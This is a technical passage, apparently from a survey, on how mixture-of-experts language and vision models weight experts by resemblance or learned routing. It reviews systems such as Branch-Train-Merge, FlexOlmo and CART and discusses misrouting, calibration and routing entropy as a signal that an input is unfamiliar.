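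Kang and colleagues suggest designing the loss so that the best constant answer is a cautious action. In their tests, a network predicted the reward for each choice, which was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so the best constant answer is to abstain. A network that drifts towards this answer on unfamiliar inputs will abstain on them. This simple strategy worked surprisingly well.

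Far from its training data, a Gaussian process falls back to its prior mean and variance. The high variance signals that the input is unfamiliar, but the mean is an ordinary prediction. In the flight data, that prediction is an average delay, which is harmless. A steering system whose prior mean is zero would drive straight ahead, which is dangerous on a bend. A default expert that takes over when no specialist fits, like the one in FlexOlmo, a language model assembled from separately trained experts, also gives an ordinary answer that doesn't show the input is unfamiliar. Pomerleau's vehicle slowed down when reconstruction was poor. This did not require any network to be right about the road, but it is safe only if nothing is following too closely.

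## Language models whose experts are weighted by resemblance to the text

Language models offer a good test of premise 2, that the expert most familiar with an input is competent on it. Several research groups have trained experts on different bodies of text and weighted them by an explicit measure of resemblance to the input. Most wanted to make training cheaper or to let organisations share models without sharing data, so they measured accuracy much more often than safety.

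### Experts as their own density models

DEMix, an early system of this kind from 2022, gave each source of text its own feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. All sources shared the rest of the network. Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, made every expert a complete language model instead. They trained one seed model on a mix of sources, copied it, and trained each copy further on a single source, such as US court opinions.

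A language model gives a probability to any text, so each expert can act as the density model for its own data. Both systems use the density rule directly by applying Bayes' rule to these probabilities. Suppose two experts have equal priors and perplexities of 20 and 22 over the first 100 tokens of a text. The first expert's probability for the text is higher by a factor of $(22/20)^{100} \approx 13{,}800$, so it gets a weight of 0.9999 on the next token. The weights would be the same if the perplexities were 2,000 and 2,200, even though both experts would then predict the text poorly.

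Li, Gururangan and colleagues compared systems trained with the same amount of computation. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better, for models with 1.3 billion parameters per expert. The new sources included computer code from GitHub and research papers on COVID-19.

| System | Eight training sources | Eight new sources |
|---|---|---|
| One dense model trained on everything | 14.2 | 18.4 |
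| DEMix | 13.7 | 17.6 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 13.0 | 16.3 |
| Same method, experts trained on random splits | 17.4 | 20.4 |

The random splits rule out the possibility that eight models beat one just because there are more of them, since experts helped only when each was trained on its own kind of text. The comparison is less fair in another respect, because the Branch-Train-Merge system has 10.4 billion parameters in total and runs every expert on every text.

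The advantage over the dense model was at least as large on new sources as on familiar ones, which supports the proposal. However, the system set its priors using 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens from each source before being tested on it. A deployed system that receives a single unfamiliar document has no such sample, and Li, Gururangan and colleagues list the need for sample text as a limitation.

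They later trained 64 experts and looked at which ones received the most weight on new sources. Film reviews from IMDB went mainly to the expert on film and television reviews, with a weight of 0.66. Congressional bills had no obvious match, and their top expert, on Supreme Court opinions, got only 0.21. Legal contracts went first to an expert on general web text (0.30) and then to one on case law (0.21). These choices look sensible, but how evenly the weights were spread was not a reliable sign of whether a source was unfamiliar. In general the weights were concentrated on a few experts for new and familiar sources alike. Tweets about COVID-19, for example, were also new, and the Twitter expert got 0.48 on them.

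### Distance to a cluster of documents

Branch-Train-Merge requires someone to label each document with its source, which is impractical for a large crawl of the web. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge, which uses an algorithm to find the groups. The method represents each document by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in other documents, and compresses the result to 100 numbers. It then divides the documents into clusters of equal size and trains one expert on each.

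When the system is in use, it describes the text so far in the same way and measures its distance $r_k$ from the centre of each cluster $k$. The weights are

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-r_k^2/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j^2/T}}.$$

This is the density rule again, with equal priors and a bell curve of variance $T/2$ around each centre. Gururangan and colleagues found that $T = 0.1$ worked best. With this value, if two clusters are at squared distances of 1.0 and 1.2, the nearer expert gets a weight of $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. It gets the same weight if the squared distances are 9.0 and 9.2.

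The choice of $T$ mattered a lot. In a system with 32 clusters, perplexity was 13.01 at $T = 0.1$ and 15.04 at $T = 1$, where the weights are much more even. The dense model scored 13.82, so the ensemble did worse than a model without experts when its weights depended too little on resemblance. Experts trained on random clusters also did worse than the dense model, and the gap grew with the number of clusters.

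With properly chosen clusters, two or more experts always beat one dense model trained on the same amount of text. A system of 16 experts, using four at a time, matched a dense model of 6.7 billion parameters with about 29% as much training computation. These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because the models are small and old. A more lasting result bears directly on premise 2. Gururangan and colleagues tested each of 32 experts on new documents from every cluster, and every expert did best on its own cluster. Some also did well on other clusters, especially those trained on chatty text full of words like "just" and "love". Others, such as the expert on text about apps and phones, did badly on almost everything else.

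Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, extended the idea to up to 1,000 clusters. Each expert is a low-rank adapter, a compact set of changes to a shared model's parameters. Their method, test-time model merging, finds the cluster centres nearest to each prompt and averages the corresponding adapters into one model. Merging ten adapters takes about as long as generating 20 tokens.

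They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the whole corpus and with *test-time training*, which fine-tunes the model separately for each prompt on the 100 training documents nearest to it. The table gives perplexities for a small Llama model with 100 experts, ten of which were active.

| Method | Wikipedia | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.674 | 2.611 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 7.849 | 2.581 |
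| Test-time model merging | 7.510 | 2.492 |
| Test-time training | 7.559 | 2.441 |

Merging performed nearly as well as test-time training, and better on Wikipedia, with less than a hundredth of the delay. The improvement was much smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where accuracy rose from 48.10% to 48.96%. Increasing the number of experts from 100 to 1,000 did not improve perplexity further.

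The method discards experts whose weight falls below a threshold, which could leave none for an unfamiliar prompt. Bertolissi and colleagues always set the threshold below $1/K$ for $K$ experts. Because the weights add up to one before this step, the largest is at least $1/K$, so at least one expert always remains. They suggest that disagreement between the merged adapters might measure uncertainty, but leave this for future work.

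They also give a small example of how distance to a centre can mislead. Suppose three training documents lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, each expert was trained on two of them, and the prompt is at 0. The expert trained on −1 and 1 has its centre at 0, so it looks like a perfect match, although it is the only one not trained on the document at 0. Tight clusters reduce this problem, and a cluster of leftovers from several subjects would make it worse.

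### Similar words and different tasks

A request to summarise a contract and a request to find the clause most harmful to the tenant use nearly the same words but need different skills. Vocabulary-based measures of resemblance cannot distinguish between them. Gururangan and colleagues acknowledge that their word-based measure relies on the assumption that vocabulary defines a domain.

Their tests show that this can hurt performance. They gave a system of 16 experts six classification tasks, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. They compared using only the expert with the nearest cluster with using only the expert that had been most accurate on eight further labelled examples of the task, regardless of resemblance.

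| Task | Typical words in the most favoured cluster | Accuracy, nearest cluster | Accuracy, expert chosen by results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of news stories | game, team, season | 47.1% | 54.5% |
| Topic of encyclopedia entries | students, school, university | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | book, film, life | 74.3% | 83.4% |
| Sentiment of Amazon reviews | book, film, life | 79.1% | 83.6% |
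| Sentiment of financial news | business, company, market | 72.9% | 74.7% |
| Hate speech on Twitter | data, software, download | 56.4% | 64.8% |
| Average | | 65.4% | 70.7% |

The hate-speech task went mostly to an expert on software, a clear mismatch. The film reviews are more instructive because their expert had trained on text about books and films, a good match by subject, but was still nine percentage points less accurate than the expert chosen by results. Judging whether a review is favourable apparently depends on something other than training on text about films.

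Part of the gap comes from the extra labelled examples. When Gururangan and colleagues chose experts using only the eight examples already in the prompt, the average was 68.1%, still better than with the nearest cluster. Averaging all 16 experts, weighted by resemblance, gave 69.9%, so this soft routing recovered most of the loss.

The dense model scored 66.2% on the same tasks, slightly more than the nearest single expert, although that expert had lower perplexity on ordinary web text. Familiarity thus predicted how well an expert would continue a text more reliably than how well it would carry out a task on that text. This seriously limits premise 2 for chatbots and agents, whose users mostly want tasks done.

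### FlexOlmo and its public default

The Allen Institute for AI released FlexOlmo in July 2025 for organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals and banks. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes how an organisation can train an expert on its own premises and contribute only the expert.

Every data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of general web text. Each owner builds a mixture of two experts. One is the public model's feedforward layers, which stay frozen, and the other is a copy of those layers that the owner trains on 50 billion tokens of private data. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, also stay frozen. Every expert therefore learns to work alongside the same public expert, and the owners can later combine their experts without training them together.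 In a test with four experts, leaving out this coordinated training reduced the average score from 44.4 to 38.8.

The router has one row of numbers $r_i$ per expert. To initialise a row, the owner passes 1,000 documents through an embedder, a separate network that turns each document into a list of numbers, and averages the results. Training on the owner's data then adjusts the row. If $h$ is the system's internal vector for a token, expert $i$ beats the public expert when

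$$r_i \cdot h + b_i > r_{\text{public}} \cdot h,$$

where $b_i$ is a negative number called the bias. Suppose that the public expert scores 2.0 on a token and the maths expert 2.3. With a bias of −0.5 the maths expert drops to 1.8 and the public expert wins. The maths expert needs a clear match, and the public expert is the default.

Unlike a background component, this default is a model, the public expert. The final system falls back on it less completely than the inequality suggests, because every layer uses the four highest-scoring of its eight experts for each token. Only one of the four can be the public expert, so at least three specialists contribute even when none of them beats it, although their weights may be small.

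The rows also may not measure resemblance. The embedder is a different network from the public model, so the rows start in different coordinates from the vectors $h$ that the router compares with them. When Shi and colleagues instead initialised the rows from the public model's own internal vectors, which share coordinates with $h$, the coding score fell from 18.2 to 8.7. They also found that rows with random starting values ended up very similar to each other. The embeddings may therefore help mainly by keeping the rows distinct.

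Shi and colleagues tested the system on 31 tasks. It combined the public expert with seven experts trained on data that stood in for closed collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. Owners could tune the router afterwards on public documents that resembled their private data. The table gives scores out of 100 for some groups of tasks and the average over all groups.

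| System | Maths | Code | News writing | Question answering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 58.8 | 42.4 |
| Matching expert alone | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 | none | not applicable |
| Branch-Train-Merge, two experts at a time | 23.1 | 24.0 | 73.6 | 57.7 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo, router not tuned | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo, router tuned | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |

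Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model and 10.1% over Branch-Train-Merge, the best earlier merging method. The averages in the table match the 10.1% figure but not the 41%, since going from 42.4 to 52.4 is a gain of 24%, and the corresponding gain in the test with four experts is 30%. Maths and code, which the public model could barely do, account for about half of the improvement in the average.

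This is strong evidence that a router can direct maths to a maths expert and benefit from doing so. The results are less favourable for question answering, which covers general tasks such as trivia and reading comprehension. No specialist existed for these tasks, so the public expert was the natural choice. Without tuning, FlexOlmo scored 5.6 points below the public model on them. In the test with four experts it had scored 58.6, almost the same as the public model, and removing the bias had lowered this to 55.6. The bias seems to have kept the public expert as the default when there were three specialists but not when there were seven, although the two tests used different numbers of questions. Tuning the router recovered the lost performance, but required examples of what each expert was for.

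Routing mistakes lower scores sharply because narrow training makes experts worse at other things. The code expert alone scored 29.5 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 and the public model scored 55.9. Shi and colleagues also had a language model name each question's domain, then used only the matching expert. With the same four experts, the maths score was 41.5 when one language model did the sorting and 21.5 when another did, compared with 50.4 for the maths expert alone.

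### Putting the experts' scores on one scale

In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains the router row for its own expert against the public expert, never against other owners' experts. Suppose the maths expert typically scores one point above the public expert on maths, and the news expert scores five points above it on news. Either margin is enough to choose correctly between that expert and the public one. But on a news story full of statistics, the news expert might outscore the maths expert by two points simply because its scores run higher.

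*DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of FlexOlmo and proposes a fix for models that handle images as well as text. After training, each owner adds a linear adapter to the private expert. Further training pushes the differences between the private and public experts' outputs towards the same standard normal distribution for every owner. Each owner also adjusts the router on a mix of private and public data, without seeing other owners' private data. The fix makes scores from different owners more comparable, but the weights still measure only relative familiarity.

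Among FlexOlmo's other successors, *FlexMoRE* (2026) keeps the router, with one row per expert, but saves memory by making some experts low-rank. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) trains the router after the experts are merged, using examples from every domain, and finds that 5% of the fine-tuning data is enough. This drops the condition that owners never pool their data, and it shifts the method from resemblance towards routers that learn from results.

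### CART

*CART* (Zhang, Hu and Zhou, 2026) makes the most literal recent use of the density rule, in a system that learns tasks one after another. The system starts from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and adds two experts for each new task. One is a projector, which translates image features into a form the language model can use, and the other is a low-rank adapter for the language model.

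For each expert, CART records the average features $\mu_k$ of its training inputs. It also keeps one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all experts of the same type. The relevance of expert $k$ to an input with features $h$ is then

$$R_k = \frac{\mathcal N(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma)}{\sum_j \mathcal N(h;\, \mu_j, \Sigma)},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the normal density. Because frozen networks produce the features, they stay in the same coordinates as tasks accumulate. The shared covariance also means that no expert can win far from the data merely by having the widest bell curve.

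If the system chose the two experts separately, it might combine a projector from one task with an adapter from another that had never been used with it. CART therefore adjusts the two sets of weights in turn, multiplying each expert's relevance by $e^{2q}$, where $q$ is the current weight of its partner, and rescaling. Suppose there are two tasks, the projectors' relevances are 0.6 and 0.4, and the adapters' are 0.3 and 0.7. After ten rounds, the projector weights are about 0.26 and 0.74 and the adapter weights 0.14 and 0.86, so the pair from the second task dominates. This adjustment makes the weights more uneven without using any new information about the input, so they are a poor measure of how certain the match is.

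After training on all eight tasks of one benchmark in sequence, CART averaged 72.92, compared with 66.82 for SAME, the best earlier method. On a second benchmark of six tasks, CART scored 75.67 and SAME scored 73.07. Most of the advantage came from coordinating the pairs. With the relevances alone as weights, CART scored 69.87 on the second benchmark, which is worse than SAME. Replacing the relevances while keeping the rest of the method also lowered the score, to 71.68.

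CART already stores the averages and covariance needed to compute a Mahalanobis distance, so it could check how familiar an input is in absolute terms with almost no extra computation. Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of routing may be less reliable for underrepresented inputs, and recommend human oversight and safety testing before deployment.

### Text outside every expert's data

Nearly all the gains so far are on inputs that some expert's training covered. The proof for density weighting gives reason to expect these gains, since it concerns familiar inputs in new proportions. The next table shows how far each system's tests went beyond familiar inputs.

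| System | Test inputs | Inputs unlike every expert's data |
|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Eight training sources and eight new ones | New sources, with sample text supplied |
| Branch-Train-Merge | The same, and training sources with their expert removed | Both kinds |
| Cluster-Branch-Train-Merge | New documents from the training corpora, six classification tasks | None chosen for being unfamiliar |
| Test-time model merging | New documents from the training corpora, an exam whose practice questions trained the experts | None |
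| FlexOlmo | 31 benchmark tasks | None chosen for being unfamiliar, but one test removed the news expert |
| CART | New examples of tasks already learned | None |

Removing an expert comes closest to the case that matters for safety, because some inputs then lose the expert that best matches them. Shi and colleagues found that FlexOlmo became worse at writing news without its news expert but changed little on other tasks. The public expert could still limit the loss, and it had scored 76.0 on news writing without training on the news collection.

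Li, Gururangan and colleagues removed experts from a smaller version of Branch-Train-Merge, which had no public default, to show that the system could forget a source on demand. They therefore counted a large rise in perplexity as a success. For each training source, they removed the matching expert and tested the others on that source. Average perplexity rose from 17.2 to 26.6, even though the seed model behind all the experts had seen every source. When the seed model had trained only on JavaScript code, perplexity rose from 19.2 to 32.8. A dense model trained on all the sources scored 19.8.

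The remaining seven experts shared the full weight throughout, as the density rule requires. A user would have received worse text and could not have told why from the weights. On this evidence, a system of specialists loses more than a general model when its coverage has a gap, although it did better than the general model on the eight new sources. The two results probably differ because of how close the nearest remaining expert was and because sample text set the priors for the new sources.

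Branch-Train-Merge could flag a text whenever the denominator of its weights is low, but this test would have the same faults as perplexity. Li, Gururangan and colleagues report perplexity only as an average over whole sources. For the largest models, it was 13.0 on training sources and 16.3 on new ones, a gap small enough that many individual texts from the two groups probably have similar perplexities.

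## What learned routers measure, and whether they give warning

Many large language models contain experts and routers that learn to score them alongside the rest of the model. These routers don't compute a density or a distance to training data. A high score could mean that choosing the expert on similar inputs lowered the training loss (which researchers call *affinity*), that the input resembles what the expert trained on (familiarity), or that the expert is likely to be accurate on it (competence). The safety argument relies on familiarity and competence, but training rewards affinity.

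On ordinary inputs the three probably go together, since the router's own choices determine which inputs each expert trains on. On other inputs they can differ. For example, an expert that specialises in punctuation could get a high score for a comma in a language the model has never seen. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (Man Yung Wong, 2026) separated affinity from competence in a small simulation with four experts. Partway through training, a reliable expert and an unreliable one swapped noise levels. A router that used affinity alone never recovered and ended with a loss of 0.154, while one that also favoured experts with small recent errors ended at 0.073. That correction requires feedback on the experts' errors, which a deployed system rarely gets on unfamiliar inputs.

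### Top-k routing and load balancing

In a sparse model, a layer may hold dozens or hundreds of small expert networks, of which only a few run on each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts per layer and uses eight. If $x$ is the internal vector for a token, the router gives expert $i$ the score $s_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$ and selects the set $S$ of the $k$ highest scores. The layer's output is

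$$h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}},$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Like the density rule's weights, the weights $g_i$ add up to one and are only relative.

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, work out what training teaches such a router. Let $C$ be the loss on the next token. As long as the selected set stays the same, the slope of the loss with respect to an expert's score is

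$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\, \nabla_h C \cdot \big(E_j(x) - h\big) & \text{if } j \in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training therefore raises a selected expert's score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. The other 120 experts in Qwen's layer did not run on this token, so it provides no evidence about whether one of them would have done better.

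Left to itself, a router may send nearly everything to a few experts. The usual remedy is an extra loss term for *load balancing*,

$$\lambda N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, \bar p_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the traffic that goes to expert $i$, $\bar p_i$ is the average probability the router gives it, $N$ is the number of experts and $\lambda$ sets the strength. With two experts, traffic shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the term is $1.08\lambda$. An even split brings it down to $\lambda$. If a batch consists entirely of mathematics, the term still pushes tokens away from the busiest experts, even if those are the mathematical ones.

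A newer method drops this term and instead adjusts a bias on each expert's score, lowering it for overused experts and raising it for underused ones. An expert can then be chosen partly because it has been underused. *Affinity Is Not Enough* points out that these biases reflect how often an expert is used, not how accurate it is. Neither the next-token loss nor either balancing method includes a measure of how common $x$ was in training.

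### Routing on uncertain tokens

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether trained routers choose well. They collected the models' own solutions to hard mathematics problems and kept only those with verified answers. For one token and one layer at a time, they replaced the router's chosen experts with each of 32 alternative sets of the same size. They drew these sets from the 32 highest-scoring experts by adding random noise to the scores. They left the rest of the model unchanged and recorded the probability it gave to the actual next token.

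The table shows results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It groups tokens by the average probability that the alternatives gave to the next token.

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's choice came first | Probability, router's choice | Probability, best of the 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
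| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

On easy tokens the choice hardly matters. On the hardest tokens, the router's choice ranked first less often than the 3% expected from picking among the 33 sets at random. But it was in the top ten 36.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% by chance, so it isn't worse than random. The alternatives are noisy variations on the router's choice, which may be why that choice tends to rank near the middle. Yoon and colleagues use the word "uninformative", which seems right.

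The gap of 20 percentage points exaggerates what a better router could gain. It is measured against the best of 33 sets, picked after the next token was known, so even a very good router would show some gap. Yoon and colleagues also acknowledge that the token in the solution may have been a lucky draw. But the pattern held in three other models, with gaps of 12 to 25 points on the hardest tokens.

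They then retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of Qwen's parameters, to prefer the sets of experts that had done better. Results on competition mathematics improved slightly in both models tested. This suggests that some errors came from poor routing, since the experts had not changed. But retraining did not solve the problem, because the new router's choice still ranked first on only about 2% of the hardest tokens.

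The mathematics problems were difficult, but probably of a kind familiar to the models. The result therefore bears on competence. A learned score can fail to identify the better experts even on familiar material, and it fails where the choice of expert matters most.

### The cost of a wrong route

In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) measured how much damage bad routing can do by replacing each token's chosen experts in a small language model with experts from the middle of the router's ranking. The loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25, which corresponds to perplexity rising from about 24 to about 1,400. They describe the middle-ranked experts as plausible but non-optimal choices. However, such a large increase suggests that choosing them is a far worse mistake than a router would normally make, at least on familiar text.

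Balancing gives experts similar amounts of traffic but doesn't make them equally good. Teng and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to put more weight on losses from experts that had recently done badly. On seven standard tests, a larger model trained this way averaged 67.7%, up from 66.3%. The change helped only slightly under forced misrouting, where the loss still rose to 7.07, an increase 4.3% smaller than before.

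Another test used 60,000 examples from six benchmark families that the model had not seen in training. The gap between the best and worst experts' losses narrowed by 7%, but the average loss did not improve (3.157, compared with 3.151 for ordinary training).

There is a theoretical case for specialised experts when routing is correct. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, study linear models whose inputs divide into blocks of features, one block per expert. Only one block carries a signal on any given input, but all of them carry noise. In the simplest case, each block is a single feature with variance $v$ and a true coefficient of 1, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and each expert's feature carries the signal on a share $p$ of inputs. The best possible squared errors are

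$$\text{specialists: } \frac{\sigma^2 v}{v + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{one dense model: } \frac{\sigma^2 v}{p\,v + \sigma^2}.$$

With two experts, $v = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 0.25$ and $p = 0.5$, the specialists' error is 0.20 and the dense model's is 0.33. The dense model does worse because it has to use both features on every input, including the feature that contains only noise.

The advantage depends on the router picking the right specialist. The wrong specialist receives only noise, and its error in this example is 1.16. The dense model has no router, so its error stays at 0.33. If the router is wrong on more than about 14% of inputs, the dense model does better overall.

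Sun and colleagues analyse a harsher case, in which a strong pattern from another expert's block appears in the input and leads the router to choose that expert. In the example, if that pattern is twice its normal size, the error is 3.72 for the wrong specialist and 2.11 for the dense model. With more experts, the formulas are hard to compare, and they conclude only that specialists can do worse in certain situations.

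In their largest experiment, a sparse image model with routed experts correctly classified 59.7% of the photographs with the heaviest added noise, compared with 46.6% for a dense model. The two were almost equal on clean photographs. However, the sparse model received images of 384 pixels a side and the dense one images of 224, and their training recipes differed, so routing may not explain the whole difference.

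### Calibration under hard and soft routing

The way a router combines experts can make the system's confidence misleading even when every expert is reliable. Wong and colleagues show that this depends on whether the routing is hard or soft.

Under hard routing, the system always gives one expert's answer. Suppose that when the router selects expert A and A states a confidence of 0.7, A is right 70% of the time. If A's kind of input becomes ten times as common, A's answers at that confidence are still right 70% of the time. In general, a calibrated system stays calibrated under any shift that leaves accuracy unchanged for each combination of selected expert and stated confidence. A shift that changes only how common each expert's region is meets this condition.

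A shift within one expert's region may not meet that condition. If A's answers at 0.7 include easy images that it gets right 90% of the time and hard ones that it gets right 50% of the time, a larger share of hard images would lower its accuracy below 0.7, and the score would no longer be calibrated. Like the theorem for density weighting, this guarantee mainly covers familiar inputs in new proportions, and it does not cover inputs unlike any in training.

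Under soft routing, a change in the proportions of different kinds of input can be enough to break calibration. An input's *configuration* is the set of router weights and expert outputs it produces. Many configurations can produce the same overall confidence. Suppose two experts both report 0.7 on every input. On half of the training inputs, the router divides the weight evenly, and the answer is right 90% of the time. On the other half, it gives all the weight to one expert, choosing each equally often, and the answer is right 50% of the time. The confidence of 0.7 matches the average accuracy in training, but it would not if one of these two groups became more common.

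Each expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives, counted by weight. Half of its total weight comes from inputs with 90% accuracy and half from inputs with 50% accuracy, which averages to 70%. The whole system is calibrated too. But suppose that after deployment, evenly divided inputs fall to 10% of the total. The system still reports 0.7, and is now right

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 54\%$$

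of the time. The shift involved no new inputs, and no expert changed its output on any of them. A check on the familiarity of each input would find nothing wrong, so the overconfidence would be silent.

The general result compares accuracy with confidence after a shift. Let $m(S)$ be the accuracy of configuration $S$ and $a(S)$ the factor by which it becomes more common. Among inputs with confidence $p$, the difference between accuracy and confidence after the shift is

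$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[a(S)\,(m(S) - p)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[a(S)\big]},$$

where both averages are over training inputs with that confidence. In the example, $a$ is 0.2 for the evenly divided inputs and 1.8 for the others, which gives $\tfrac12(0.2)(0.2) + \tfrac12(1.8)(-0.2) = -0.16$. Calibration survives every such shift only if each configuration is individually calibrated. Wong and colleagues expect the worst trouble where several experts have substantial weight and disagree, because the confidence there is a compromise that depends heavily on the weights.

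A system can't observe in advance which configurations will become more common. The remedy is to give harder examples more weight in training, so that an example with loss $L$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\eta L}$. With $\eta = 1$, an example with a loss of 2 counts 6.7 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. *Robust MoE* applies this weighting to every example. *Robust Filtered* keeps the ordinary loss and adds the reweighted one only for examples where the experts disagree substantially or the mixture does worse than its best expert.

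Wong and colleagues tested both on images whose labels people disagreed about and on detecting toxicity in online comments that mention demographic groups. They also tested both on sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. The table gives accuracy followed by expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Method | Ambiguous images | Comments | Sketches |
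|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 64.8%, 0.276 | 86.7%, 0.105 | 63.7%, 0.217 |
| Soft-routed mixture | 63.7%, 0.281 | 86.6%, 0.108 | 66.7%, 0.183 |
| Mixture, each expert calibrated separately | 63.7%, 0.262 | 86.6%, 0.101 | 66.7%, 0.190 |
| Robust MoE | 61.2%, 0.074 | 86.8%, 0.037 | 66.6%, 0.033 |
| Robust Filtered | 62.4%, 0.122 | 86.9%, 0.040 | 67.0%, 0.065 |

Calibrating the experts separately made little difference, as the theory suggests, while reweighting cut the error by more than half in every case shown. But reweighting sometimes lowered accuracy. When paintings were the unfamiliar style, Robust MoE was 69.2% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary mixture.

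These experiments give stronger support to the remedy than to the diagnosis. The single network has no router, yet it was about as badly calibrated as the mixture on the ambiguous images and the comments. Much of the error there was probably ordinary overconfidence, which the reweighting would also reduce. Training a single network with the same reweighting, or testing a hard-routed mixture, would help settle whether routing was to blame, but the main comparison includes neither. All the mixtures had four experts. Wong and colleagues expect the problem to persist, and perhaps get worse, in large sparse models, but they have not yet tested any.

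### Alarms from the router

A learned router might still give warning if its weights look different on unfamiliar inputs. One candidate signal is the *routing entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the router's probability for expert $i$ before it discards any experts. With eight experts, $H$ ranges from 0, when one expert gets everything, to $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, when all get equal shares. An alarm based on it assumes that routers are decisive on familiar inputs and hesitant on unfamiliar ones. The density rule does the reverse in the earlier two-expert example, where the entropy is highest at $x = 2$ and almost zero at the foreign input $x = 10$. A learned router may behave differently, so the assumption needs testing.

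In *Unseen Data Detection using Routing Entropy in Mixture-of-Experts for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lee, Shin and Park (2026) tested routing entropy on a network that labels each part of a road scene. They trained the network on 20,000 simulated daytime images, then gave it five kinds of unfamiliar image. They compared routing entropy with prediction entropy, which applies the same formula to the network's final class probabilities. The table gives AUROCs.

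| Unfamiliar images | Routing entropy | Prediction entropy | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.984 | 0.860 | 0.995 |
| Heavy fog | 0.792 | 0.956 | 0.936 |
| Blur | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.891 |
| Random black pixels | 0.932 | 0.724 | 0.960 |
| Real photographs | 0.996 | 0.897 | 1.000 |

Routing entropy did very well at night and on real photographs, and adding it to prediction entropy helped in every condition except fog. The combination helped on blurred images even though neither signal was strong alone. In fog, routing entropy falsely accepted 32% of the images at the usual threshold, compared with 12% for prediction entropy, and Lee and colleagues do not know why. A designer who had tested only night scenes and photographs would have had no reason to expect this weakness. The evidence comes from a single network with one layer of eight experts.

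*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports less favourable results. Ray trained a mixture of five experts on CIFAR-10 and used one minus the largest gate weight as the uncertainty score. The unfamiliar images were house numbers, objects from CIFAR-100 and random noise.

| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 objects | Noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate weight | 0.721 | 0.644 | 0.749 | 0.705 |
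| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Ray's combined detector | 0.937 | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.948 |

Gate weight beat plain Mahalanobis distance on average but did worse than the other scores, including the ordinary confidence of a network with no experts. The method in the last row also uses Mahalanobis distance, but computes it from features at two depths of the network and combines it with two other signals. Ray trained the combiner on house numbers and noise, so the CIFAR-100 objects were the only kind of unfamiliar image it had not seen in training. On those, the method scored 0.908, still far above the gate weight.

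*Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that unusual routes could serve as another alarm. In the models studied, merging the parameters of several specialised models changed the selected experts in 27% to 54% of cases. The size of a change did not predict whether restoring the original route would help, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

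Different experts can apparently produce nearly the same result together. Wang and colleagues measured this by cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The combined outputs of the old and new routes had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, although even the closest pairs of individual experts that had been swapped averaged less than 0.1. But after they severely disrupted routing by scrambling the router's scores in all 16 layers of one model, restoring the clean routes raised accuracy by 27 to 33 percentage points. An unusual route is therefore weak evidence of a problem, though these tests used merged models on ordinary tasks, not unfamiliar inputs.

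### The wrong expert or no right one

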